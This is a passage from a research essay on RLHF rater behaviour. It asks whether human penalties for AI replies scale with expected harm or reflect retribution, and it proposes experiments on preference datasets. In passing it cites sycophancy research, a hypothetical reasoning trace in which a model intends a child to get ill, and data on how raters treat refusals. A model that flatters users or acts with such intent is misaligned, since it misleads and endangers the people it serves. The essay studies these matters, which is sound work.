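People also disagreed about as much when they used the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Comparing scores with choices under the same rule gives 63.1% agreement. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they may combine different numbers of people's judgments. Still, ordinary disagreement between raters could account for much of the mismatch between methods.

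The raters' explanations don't show how comparison affects ratings either. In one example, people choosing between two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring replies one at a time marked the dense one down heavily. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, where people score denser replies higher but prefer accuracy when choosing. Neither pattern gives much reason to expect comparison to make raters care more about harm.

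The researchers also used an AI judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its scores and choices matched in 42% of about 42,000 comparisons and gave opposite winners in 8.9%. Its choices were ties in 47.1% of comparisons, compared with 30.9% for people, partly because the researchers recorded a tie whenever the judge changed its choice after they swapped the order of the replies. Some of its inconsistency therefore came from the order of the replies, which has nothing to do with harm. The model is from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to current AI judges.

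How people evaluated replies affected which kind of training looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI judge's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people compared the selected replies with those of a reference model, training on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over the untrained baseline, and training on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored replies singly, the gains were 4.3 points for training on choices and 5.0 for training on scores. That 0.7-point difference is too small to interpret with 553 prompts, so the safest conclusion is that the large advantage of training on choices disappeared when people judged replies one at a time.

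People in the experiment who saw two replies chose between them instead of scoring them, so both the number of replies and the type of judgment changed. Sunstein and colleagues used the same scale for separate and side-by-side judgments, which makes it easier to attribute a change to the comparison. A test of proportionality should therefore ask raters who see two replies to score each one.

### An insult and an overdose, apart and together

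An experimenter could randomly divide raters into three groups. The first would see only the reply that insults the parent but gives the correct dose. The second would see only the polite reply that recommends ten times the correct dose. The third would see both replies on one screen, in random order, and read both before scoring either. Raters would take between 0 and 10 points off each reply they saw.

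Every screen should state the correct dose and the share of parents who would follow the advice. Otherwise, raters who saw both replies could notice that one dose was ten times the other and catch an error that raters who saw only one reply had missed. The two groups' scores would then differ because one group had more information, even if both had weighed harm properly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overdose does ten times as much expected harm as the insult, and that the average penalties are as follows:

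| Reply | Scored alone | Scored together | In proportion to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude, correct dose | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Polite, tenfold dose | 4.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

Alone, the insult loses 1 point more than the overdose. Together, the overdose loses 4.5 points more than the insult. The order has reversed, and the gap between the replies has shifted toward harm by

$$(9.0 - 4.5) - (4.0 - 5.0) = 5.5$$

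If scores vary as much as in the futility example, about 100 raters per group would again usually be enough to detect the 1-point difference between the replies scored alone. If experimenters didn't find that difference, they could report a shift but not a reversal.

As in Texas, nearly all of the change in this example is in the more harmful case. The insult still loses 4.5 points, although its harm justifies only 1. Joint evaluation has corrected the order of the penalties but not their ratio, which is 1 to 2 when it should be 1 to 10. A developer who trains on choices would get the right preference for this pair, but one who trains directly on the scores would still penalise insults too heavily relative to overdoses.

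### Why a reversal wouldn't reveal the motive

If raters estimate harm the same way in all three groups, the reversal shows that the separate scores weren't proportionate to the harm. But raters who care only about consequences could still have given those scores. Some might have read the scale as running from the mildest rude reply to the worst, and put this insult in the middle. Others might have read it as running from a trivial medical error to a lethal one, and put the overdose just below the middle.

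Caution could also lead raters to give an insult and an overdose similar penalties, whatever their motives. *Assessing Punitive Damages* sets out the hypothesis that people who see only one case tend to place it near the middle of a scale with fixed ends, and raters might do the same when they see each reply alone.

Retributive raters could also change their scores. Someone who thinks a graver wrong deserves a heavier penalty may realise only on seeing both replies that nearly poisoning a toddler is much graver than being rude. Sunstein and colleagues regard people's desire to punish as firmly retributive, because it depends on how outrageous the act was and how much harm it did. On their view, comparison can make these judgments more consistent without making them less retributive. Proportionate scores in joint evaluation are therefore not good evidence of a consequence-tracking motive either.

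The experimenter can test whether scale use explains the disproportion by giving half of each group two reference points. For example, a reply with a harmless spelling mistake would lose 0 points, and one that recommends a dose certain to kill would lose 10. If, with these references, the insult lost 1.5 points when scored alone and the overdose lost 8, most of the original disproportion would have come from how raters read the scale. If the insult still lost 5 points, and the raters' own harm estimates didn't justify that penalty, retribution would be a more plausible explanation.

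### When comparison misleads

Seeing two replies together can also draw attention to the wrong feature. Suppose both replies recommend the tenfold dose and only one contains an insult. A rater who has to choose will sensibly pick the polite one, but that choice gives no information about the overdose, because both replies share it. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to penalize insults but not overdoses. A rater who scored each reply separately could mark both down for the overdose.

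Raters may also exaggerate small differences that a user would never notice. A parent normally receives only one reply, so a slightly less friendly greeting may matter to the rater but not to the parent. In a reply to the legal scholar Mark Kelman, Sunstein and colleagues accept that people sometimes judge better when they compare a case only with others of its kind. They claim only that most people would usually have more confidence in judgments made in a broad context.

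The penalty also depends on which outputs are compared. Sunstein and colleagues oppose simply showing jurors other cases, partly because a lawyer could choose cases that push the award up or down. An AI developer could skew penalties in the same way by accident. In joint evaluation, raters might deduct 4.5 points for the insult when it appears beside a reply that gives an overdose, but 7 when it appears beside a kind reply with the correct dose.

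The experimenter should therefore pair each reply with several others, including one with the same kind of fault. If raters mainly compare faults within a category, penalties for a mild and a severe insult should change little when the two appear together. If those penalties shift as much as the penalties for the insult and the overdose, the cause is more likely a general effect of seeing two replies than a comparison between different kinds of harm.

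## Can regression on one rater's scores reveal what that rater is penalising?

Regression on one rater's scores can reveal what that rater penalises, though not why, if the replies are carefully designed. In this method, called policy capturing, the rater scores many replies, and a regression estimates how much each feature of a reply changes that person's scores. Analysing each rater separately avoids a problem with group averages, which can hide raters who penalise different things. If half the raters mark down only contempt and the other half only dangerous doses, the group will seem to care moderately about both.

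### Cues and judgments

Policy capturing developed from the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. People often can't observe what they have to judge, so they infer it from cues, as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms or a rater infers harm from a reply's dose and wording. One side of the lens represents the task and the other the person's judgment, and fully understanding a judgment requires studying both (Brunswik Society, 2025).

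Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit Hammond, a student of Brunswik, with pioneering the use of the model to study clinical judgments. The Brunswik Society (2022) traces the term "policy capturing" to Christal and Bottenberg and links it to work at an American air force base in the early 1960s. Cooksey's *Judgement Analysis* (1996) is a researchers' guide to the theory and methods.

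The consequence-tracking baseline describes how an AI reply's features affect the harm it does, which is the task side of the lens model. The regression describes how the same features affect the rater's score, which is the judgment side. If the rater scores replies only on harm and estimates it correctly, the two sides should match.

### An equation for one rater

An experimenter could vary five features of a chatbot's replies, using two levels of each. The numbers here are again invented:

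- **Severity ($S$):** an overdose would do 40 units of harm (double the correct dose) or 200 (ten times the dose).
- **Probability ($q$):** 1% or 5% of parents would follow the advice.
- **Recurrence ($k$):** the fault will occur in 10 or 20 of every 10,000 conversations.
- **Intent ($I$):** the reasoning trace shows a model that wants to help but miscalculates (0), or one that wants the child to get ill (1).
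- **Tone ($T$):** the opening sentence is neutral (0) or contemptuous (1), and a filter deletes it before the parent sees it.

These features combine in 32 ways. If the rater scores all 32 replies, contempt will appear as often with the double dose as with the tenfold one, and the same is true of every other pair of features. The regression can then separate their effects:

$$P = b_0 + b_S S + b_q q + b_{Sq} Sq + b_k k + b_I I + b_T T + e$$

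$P$ is the penalty, $e$ is the part of it that the equation doesn't explain, and each $b$ is a weight. For instance, $b_T$ is how many points the rater adds to the penalty for contempt when everything else stays the same.

The product $Sq$ is the expected harm. The equation needs this term because raising the probability from 1% to 5% adds 8 units of expected harm for the tenfold dose but only 1.6 for the double dose. On the report baseline, $b_{Sq}$ is 1 and the other weights are 0. A rater trying to teach the model might also put weight on recurrence, so the instructions should ask raters to report harm.

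The experimenter could avoid making the purpose obvious by spreading the features across questions about medicine, electrical repairs and legal deadlines, and by pairing combinations with topics differently for each rater. Some combinations will still look odd, such as a malicious trace followed by a warm reply.

### Two raters with the same average

Consider a smaller version in which only expected harm ($H$) and tone vary. Two raters, Ana and Ben, give these penalties on a scale with no upper limit:

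| Reply | Expected harm | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double dose, neutral | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tenfold dose, neutral | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Double dose, contemptuous | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Tenfold dose, contemptuous | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| **Average** | **6** | **7** | **7** |

Ana and Ben have the same average penalty, and their penalties even have the same spread. But the regressions give very different equations:

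$$P_{\text{Ana}} = H + 2T \qquad\qquad P_{\text{Ben}} = 1.5 + 0.25H + 8T$$

Ana gives harm the same weight as the report baseline does, and she takes off 2 extra points for contempt. Ben takes off 8 points for a sneer that the parent never saw, but only 2 more points for a tenfold dose than for a double dose.

Ben may think that the tenfold dose has an expected harm of only 4, and if so, his penalties for the neutral replies match his own estimates exactly. Rerunning the regression with his estimates would test this, but his 8-point penalty for contempt would still need another explanation.

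Researchers often report standardised weights, which measure how many standard deviations the score changes when a feature changes by one standard deviation. Ana's are 0.97 for harm and 0.24 for tone, while Ben's are 0.24 and 0.97. Researchers can use these weights to compare features measured in different units, but the weights depend on which replies the experimenter chose. If the more dangerous reply had an expected harm of 3 instead of 10 and Ana scored by the same equation, her standardised weights would be 0.45 for harm and 0.89 for tone, and she would appear to penalise mainly contempt.

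*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for using raw weights because they measure the expected change in the rating for each unit of a cue and stay the same when the cues become more or less correlated. Raw weights are also the better choice here because the baseline predicts a raw weight of one penalty point per unit of expected harm.

### How many replies must each rater score?

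A common rule of thumb is to collect at least five scores per feature, and preferably ten. The 32 replies just meet the lower figure, since the equation has six weights besides the constant. But the number also depends on how consistent the rater is and how small an effect matters. For a feature that is present in half of $N$ replies and unrelated to the other features, the standard error of its effect is about

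$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the part of the scores that the equation doesn't explain. If $s$ is 2 points, 32 replies give a standard error of 0.7. The experimenter would then have slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting Ana's 2-point penalty for contempt. Detecting a 1-point penalty equally reliably would take about 130 replies.

The best evidence of what happens with too few scores comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). The study applied policy capturing to PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people scored 29,347 replies from 21 language models. That is about 21 replies per person, or fewer than two for each of the 12 features the study measured. Weights estimated separately from two random halves of each person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.021.

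People did seem to differ in what they rewarded. Chen and colleagues estimated that people's stable weights on reply length had a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23. In their simulations, differences of about this size produced very low correlations between the halves with so few conversations. A developer who labelled individual PRISM raters as retributive from their weights would therefore be relying mostly on noise.

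Having a rater score some replies twice helps to measure the rater's consistency. Suppose Ben scores eight of the 32 replies again a day later, slightly altered so that he doesn't recognise them, and the correlation between his first and second scores is 0.8. Then about 80% of the variation in his scores is stable, and even a perfect equation could explain no more than that. If the regression explains only 50%, Ben is probably responding consistently to something the equation leaves out. Eight pairs give only a rough estimate, so the experimenter should combine the results for many raters.

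*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This is a good reason to measure consistency, but not necessarily to discard the inconsistent raters, who may also differ from the others in their values or in how well they understood the task.

### Pooling raters without averaging them away

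When each rater has scored few replies, a multilevel model can combine information from everyone while still estimating individual weights. It assumes that raters' weights vary around a group average with a standard deviation of $\tau$. In a simple version, the best estimate for one rater is

$$w \times \text{own weight} + (1 - w) \times \text{group average}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

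where SE is the standard error of that rater's own weight. Suppose that raters take off 2 points for contempt on average, and that $\tau$ is also 2. If Ben's own weight of 8 has a standard error of 0.7, the model will estimate his weight at 7.3. If he has scored so few replies that the standard error is 2, it will estimate 5.

This correction is sensible on average, but it may mislead if retributive raters are a small, distinct minority. If most raters ignore contempt and a few punish it heavily, the model will make those few look milder than they are. The experimenter should also plot the uncorrected weights and see whether they form separate groups.

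*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a multilevel model to find where raters disagree. In Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies, raters varied most in their preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The same approach could estimate what share of raters penalise contempt when the harm stays the same.

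### Regressions on existing preference data

Researchers have already run regressions on large sets of human choices between replies, mostly for whole groups of raters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, wanted to know whether people's choices encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset, HH-RLHF, on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, polite or friendly. They then fitted

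$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply $A$ has more of feature $i$, -1 if $B$ does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly that feature predicts the choice.

The regression equation predicted 71.3% of choices in new data, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. A single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points, and agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. However, none of the features measured how much harm a reply would do or what the model that wrote it intended.

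*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) came closer by including politeness, harmlessness and errors at three levels of severity among its 29 features. It studied choices on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' replies. Movva and colleagues later did not choose the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that finds recurring patterns, on the differences between replies, and used a language model to describe each pattern. They did this for seven datasets and estimated how each pattern changed a reply's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, after adjusting for length.

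The table gives some results that are relevant to harm. The figures from Li and colleagues are averages across several kinds of request.

| Study | Data | Feature of a reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Fewer severe errors | Preferred 62.9% of the time |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Fewer moderate errors | Preferred 52.5% of the time |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Fewer minor errors | Preferred 49.0% of the time |
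| Movva and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | Win rate falls by 31 points |
| Movva and colleagues | HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | Win rate falls by 14 points |
| Chen and colleagues | PRISM | More refusal or disclaimer language | Score falls by 2.14 points out of 100 |
| Chen and colleagues | PRISM | More caution phrases | Score rises by 0.05 points (not significant) |

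The preference against severe errors is consistent with either motive. Some raters may not have noticed the minor errors. The measurements could also understate the weight raters gave to errors compared with tone, because random mistakes in measuring a feature usually make its weight look smaller than it is. When Li and colleagues checked GPT-4-Turbo's labels, they agreed with 93.1% of its ratings of general features such as politeness, but only 85.1% of the errors it detected.

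People on Chatbot Arena strongly disliked refusals. For unsafe requests, Li and colleagues also found that harmlessness and politeness were among the features people liked least. These ratings don't necessarily show indifference to harm, because people were judging answers to their own requests, and someone who asks for dangerous instructions may simply be annoyed not to get them. A rater scoring replies to other people's questions doesn't have that reason to dislike a refusal.

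The near-zero weight on caution phrases is also weak evidence that raters are indifferent to safety. In a survey, PRISM participants gave safety an average importance of 80.5 out of 100. They didn't see replies with more caution phrases as safer, so the phrases were probably a poor measure of perceived safety. Participants who cared more about a quality also tended to give higher scores to models that other people saw as strong on it. Experimenters should ask people how harmful a reply seems before concluding that they ignore harm.

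More recent work has applied the method to other features and judges. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that nuanced reasoning strongly predicted which reply a user would score highest. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared AI judges with people and found that one judge, GPT-5.1, favoured replies from OpenAI's models by 12 percentage points more than people did.

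None of these researchers set out to test retribution, and their data couldn't have tested it properly. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can measure a preference for a feature only if the replies differ in that feature. To measure a preference about intent, the dataset would need replies that do the same harm but appear to come from models with different aims. Similar regressions on reward-model scores would have the same problem if they used ordinary replies.

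### When harm and offensiveness occur together

In ordinary outputs, the features of interest often occur together. A reply that mocks a user's illness may also recommend something dangerous. If harm and offensiveness have a correlation of $r$, the number of scores needed to estimate their separate weights with the same precision increases by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

A correlation of 0.9 would require more than five times as many scores.

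Leaving out a feature causes a different problem, because the regression will credit its effect to whatever occurs with it. Suppose a rater takes off 4 points for malice and nothing for contempt. If 70% of contemptuous replies look malicious, compared with 20% of neutral ones, a regression that includes only contempt will give it a weight of

$$4 \times (0.7 - 0.2) = 2$$

This is as large as Ana's weight, although the rater doesn't care about contempt at all.

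In research on sycophancy, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. People preferred somewhat more validating replies on average, but the largest preferences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. If a regression has no term for validity, we could misread some of people's preference for correct answers as a taste for flattery.

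Sharma and colleagues tested for missing features by removing each measured feature in turn and checking whether the other weights changed much. They found consistent trends. This check is sensible, but it can't rule out a missing feature that is more closely related to the others than any they measured.

Varying the features independently keeps them uncorrelated in the materials, but raters may still infer one from another. A rater who reads a contemptuous opening may assume the model is malicious even when the trace looks benign. The regression weight on contempt would then include a penalty for imagined malice. Asking raters what intent they attribute to the model would help detect this.

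### Why outrage doesn't belong in the equation

An experimenter might be tempted to measure how outraged each reply makes the rater and add outrage to the equation. This could remove the very effect the experiment is meant to find. Suppose that contempt makes Ben 4 units more outraged, and that he takes off 2 points for each unit of outrage. Without outrage in the equation, the weight on contempt is 8. With outrage included, it is

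$$8 - 4 \times 2 = 0$$

Ben still penalises contempt. The second equation only compares replies that outrage him equally, so it leaves out the effect contempt has on his scores by outraging him. A separate regression that predicts outrage from the same features would be better. If contempt increases both outrage and penalties while harm stays the same, outrage is a plausible explanation for the penalties, although the experimenter still can't be sure it caused them.

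### What moved the score, and why

Even an accurate regression weight can mislead about a rater's motives. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability reduced a reply's win rate by 34 percentage points. The raters seem to have been penalising irrelevance rather than environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, and 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

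Ben's 8-point penalty for contempt could also have several explanations. He may think the model deserves it, that a contemptuous model will do more harm later, or that his guidelines require a low score for rudeness. Giving both versions the same safety record, or removing the guidelines, would help distinguish these explanations. Policy capturing makes such tests more informative because the experimenter can see whether the whole group's weights fall a little or a few raters' weights fall a lot.

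By the end, Ana and Ben will have compared many insults with many overdoses, which may make their later scores more proportionate than their early ones. The experimenter can check for this by randomising the order separately for each rater and analysing everyone's first score. These are separate evaluations, so if contempt has a much larger weight in them than in the later scores, the captured policies will understate how raters treat contempt when they see a reply on its own.

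## Do penalties in existing preference datasets grow with the harm?

Penalties in existing preference datasets probably grow with the harm, but no published study seems to have measured how steeply. Public datasets contain hundreds of thousands of human choices between AI outputs, so researchers could study penalties without collecting more choices. Most of these datasets don't record how much harm each reply would do, but new annotators could estimate it. Researchers could then test whether raters penalised replies in proportion to harm, although they couldn't tell from this why raters did so.

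### Re-annotating old choices

The experimenter would take four steps:

1. Sample replies that raters rejected, along with the replies they preferred, and include extra pairs on the most dangerous topics.
2. Ask new annotators to estimate the expected harm of each reply. They would see one reply at a time and wouldn't learn which one the original rater rejected, because people who know that a reply lost may look for reasons why.
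3. Ask a separate group to record tone and refusal style, such as whether a reply is contemptuous and whether it refuses without explanation.
4. Regress the original penalty on the differences in harm, tone and refusal style.

If the original raters gave scores, the penalty is the gap between the two scores. If they only chose, the experimenter can label the replies A and B at random and fit

$$P(\text{rater rejects } A) = \sigma\big(b_H \Delta H + b_T \Delta T + b_R \Delta R\big)$$

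where $\Delta H$ is how much more expected harm A would do than B, and $\Delta T$ and $\Delta R$ are the differences in contempt and in unexplained refusal.

Suppose $b_H$ is 0.1 and $b_T$ is 0.8 (both numbers are invented). Raters then penalize contempt as much as 8 units of expected harm, on top of any harm the new annotators attribute to the contempt itself. If an insult does 1 unit of harm and a double dose does 2, about 67% of raters would prefer a polite reply with the double dose to an insulting reply with the correct dose.

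Refusal style needs its own term because some guidelines tell raters to reward it. Under the guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a bare refusal always scores 0 for harmlessness, while a reply that gives thorough reasons to avoid harm can score 2 or 3. A curt refusal to explain how to make a poison hurts nobody, so its low score has little to do with harm. Without the term, an experimenter could think raters were penalizing a reply disproportionately when they were following the guidelines.

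### What the datasets offer

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, describe a public dataset with 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 preference judgments. Annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and gave the unsafe ones a severity level:

- **Minor harm** causes slight discomfort and needs no outside help.
- **Moderate harm** may injure or even kill individuals, and needs help from professionals or the government.
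- **Severe harm** affects whole groups, and needs national or international resources.

An insult would count as minor harm, and advice that killed one toddler would count as only moderate harm. The levels also leave out how likely someone is to act on the answer, which the scale in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* includes.

A bigger problem is that raters saw the safety labels, along with analysis by GPT-4, before they chose between answers. Under the guidelines, they could also use severity levels to choose the safer answer. A strong relation between severity and choice could therefore mean only that raters trusted the labels. Pairs whose answers have the same severity level partly avoid this problem. In one example, both answers explain how to steal secrets from a government database and both count as severe, but raters still had to choose the safer one. New annotators could estimate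 the smaller differences in harm within such pairs.

They would need clear instructions, though. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-judged PKU-SafeRLHF answers under a stricter rubric. Most of the labels that changed were on borderline answers, which presented facts neutrally but could still help someone do harm. Two careful groups can therefore disagree systematically because they define harm differently.

For the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, crowd workers tried to provoke harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two. They had no severity labels or definition of harm to follow. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) point out that the dataset gives every pair equal weight, although some conversations are about violent crimes and others are about alphabet soup.

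They also read 4,200 replies that raters had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by writing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. In that last group, we can't infer from the rater's choice how far the rejected reply fell below an acceptable one, so the new annotators must estimate the harm of both replies. They should also record whether each reply makes sense, because a preference for coherent text could otherwise distort the weight on harm.

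Some newer collections grade harm more finely. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) collected more than 82,000 harm ratings from annotators who didn't know which model had written each reply. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,000 ratings of prompts, rather than replies, from 100 people. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) had four computer science students score 120 replies for helpfulness and harm. An experimenter could regress one score on the other, but the sample is small, and a rater who finds a reply harmful may also call it unhelpful.

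Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, measured the size of penalties, which preference datasets rarely record. They showed people pairs of replies from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and asked how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 of these judgments. The payments were hypothetical and covered any kind of improvement, and one of the high values was for replacing an error message with a proper answer.

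| Dataset | Penalty | Measure of harm | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Choice | Three severity levels | Raters saw safety labels before choosing |
| HH-RLHF | Choice | None | The preferred reply is often harmful or nonsensical |
| CardinalPrefs | Hypothetical payment | None | Payments reflect usefulness as well as harm |
| *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* | None | Five-point scale | No preferences to explain |
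| PluriHarms | None | Scale from 0 to 100 | People rated prompts, not replies |
| *OpenSafeIntent* | Helpfulness score | Scale from 0 to 3 | Only 120 replies |

Re-annotating the HH-RLHF pairs in CardinalPrefs looks like the best first study, because the payments already measure the size of each penalty and new annotators would only have to rate the harm.

### When agreement stands in for size

Most datasets contain only choices, so a reward model has to infer how bad a reply is from how often raters reject it. If a share $p$ of raters reject a reply, the Bradley-Terry model implies that its reward is lower than the alternative's by

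$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose that 90% of raters reject a reply with an obvious spelling mistake in favour of the same reply spelled correctly, but only 60% reject a tenfold overdose in favour of the correct dose, because the others don't notice the error. A reward model that fits these shares would have a gap of 2.20 between the first pair of replies and 0.41 between the second, so it would penalise the spelling mistake more than five times as heavily as the overdose. This could happen even if no rater were retributive or thought that spelling mattered much.

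Real datasets typically contain one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum note, so nobody can calculate the share for a given pair. The reward model has to estimate it from choices between similar replies.

People often agree more when one reply is much worse, so agreement can reflect the size of the difference. But they also agree about mild cases that are clear. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators graded how harmful prompts were on a four-point scale. In comparisons of two annotators' grades for the same prompt, both chose "completely harmful" 23.9% of the time and "completely safe" 15.6% of the time. Agreement was strongest at these two extremes, so it partly measures how clear a case is.

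Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that learns only from choices can always find the model a developer would prefer. For example, two developers might be choosing between a model that is more polite and one that gives safer doses. One cares mainly about manners and the other mainly about doses. Both prefer polite replies to rude ones and correct doses to wrong ones, so they would make identical choices on every prompt and produce the same dataset, even though they want different models.

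Training on payments seems to help a little. On new data, a model trained on payments produced the preferred reply about as often as one trained on choices (51.6% against 51.1%). When the researchers gave more weight to pairs with higher payments, the payment-trained model did better (56.7% against 52.8%). It did worse on style (55.6% against 66.7%). This is modest evidence that training on choices alone puts too much weight on small faults.

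### The closest published results

Ji and colleagues come closest to reporting how preferences vary with severity. They used raters' comparisons and safety labels to train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. They then asked people to grade the safety of answers and found that the cost scores were well calibrated to these grades. The scores crossed zero at the boundary between unsafe and safe grades.

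The crossing point is expected, because training pushed the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The relation across the grades is more informative. But the model was trained on data from raters who had seen safety labels, so we can't tell how much they would have penalised severe harm without the labels.

The Chatbot Arena figures from Li, Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study also suggest that penalties rise with the severity of the error. The implied reward gaps are 0.53 for severe errors, 0.10 for moderate ones and -0.04 for minor ones. However, a severe error in a history essay may do no harm, so this rise isn't necessarily a response to harm.

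### Do the labels record preferences at all?

We should check that the rater had an opinion before asking what motivated a penalty. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters don't have one. A label could reflect a genuine preference, a preference the rater constructed on the spot, a misunderstanding of the task, or no opinion.

In PRISM, one rater scored the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 57% of them to the rater having no real opinion. That percentage covers only the inconsistent cases, so it doesn't mean that most labels are meaningless.

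They found that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment for 18.6% of prompts, but this was in PluriHarms, where people rated the harm of prompts and never compared replies. Li and colleagues had looked for prompts that divide people, and a narrow majority is easy to reverse, so the figure could be much lower in an ordinary preference dataset.

On average, the more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half did. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although Ghafouri and colleagues also describe the 13.2-point difference as the effect of filtering. Some of the difference may come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, excluding inconsistent annotators from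 a re-annotation would probably raise the harm estimates, so an experimenter should report the results with and without them.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three roles that raters can have. They can extend the developer's own judgment, provide evidence about something such as harm, or have the authority to decide how a model should behave. Estimated harm is a natural standard for ratings meant as evidence of harm, but not necessarily for ratings in the other two roles. Developers often mix these roles. HH-RLHF's developers seemed to rely on crowd workers' knowledge, but they also ran a Slack channel to discuss hard cases, which mixed their own views into the labels.

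### What a flat or rising slope would mean

If penalties barely rise with the new harm estimates, the original raters may have been insensitive to scale. They might have penalised every dangerous reply by about the same amount, whether it endangered one person or a thousand. Penalties measured from choices also have a ceiling, because once everyone rejects a reply, making it more harmful can't increase the share who reject it.

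Noise would flatten the slope too. If raters recorded the wrong choice at random a quarter of the time, a true rejection rate of 90% would appear as 70%, and one of 60% as 55%. The implied reward gaps would fall from 2.20 and 0.41 to 0.85 and 0.20, so the difference between them would shrink by almost two-thirds.

*RLTHF* (2025) suggests that HH-RLHF contains a lot of noise. The researchers reversed the 25% of its labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and training on the altered labels produced a better model. Some of the reversed labels may have recorded unusual but sincere views, including retributive ones, so the result doesn't prove that a quarter of the original choices were mistakes.

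A shortage of severe cases could also hide a real increase in penalties with harm. If only 2% of 1,000 sampled pairs involve severe harm, the rejection rate for severe harm is estimated from 20 pairs. An estimate of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Sampling more of these pairs would help if the dataset contains enough of them.

The original raters and the new annotators may also disagree about what is severe. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) examines harmfulness scores from 0 to 4 that people gave to AI-generated images. For each score, it calculates the share of images that trained experts had called unsafe. If higher scores mean more severe harm, this share should rise with every step. Among East Asian raters, it didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3, although groups of these raters separated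 safe images from unsafe ones about as well as others did.

When Mishra and colleagues used the rest of the crowd's judgment as the standard instead of the experts', groups of Black raters appeared the least responsive to severity. The same scores can therefore look more or less responsive depending on whose view of harm is the standard. An experimenter should recruit new annotators with backgrounds similar to the original raters' and check whether the slope changes with a different panel.

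A finding that penalties rise with harm would be easier to believe, but it would not make the motive any easier to identify, because retributive penalties can also rise with harm, even in exact proportion.

Re-annotation is more useful for finding particular penalties that are out of proportion. If raters rejected contemptuous replies much more often than the harm estimates can explain, something other than the estimated harm affected their choices. That could be retribution, another reason for penalising contempt, or harm to users' feelings that the new annotators underestimated. Old datasets rarely contain the information needed to separate these explanations, but an experimenter could show new raters the pairs with the most disproportionate penalties, giving both models the same safety record.

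## Does asking raters to estimate harm remove the retributive part of a score?

Asking raters to estimate harm probably removes only some of the retributive part of a score. A rater who estimates injuries and their probabilities doesn't have to decide how bad the reply is overall, so the score depends less on what they think the model deserves. But people who blame someone for a harm also tend to think the harm was bigger, so blame can still affect the score through the estimates.

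### One reply scored both ways

A condemnation score is a single overall rating of how bad or unacceptable an output is. With a harm-estimation rubric, raters instead estimate separately who is affected, how severe, likely, and reversible the harm is, and what benefit the user loses compared with an acceptable reply.

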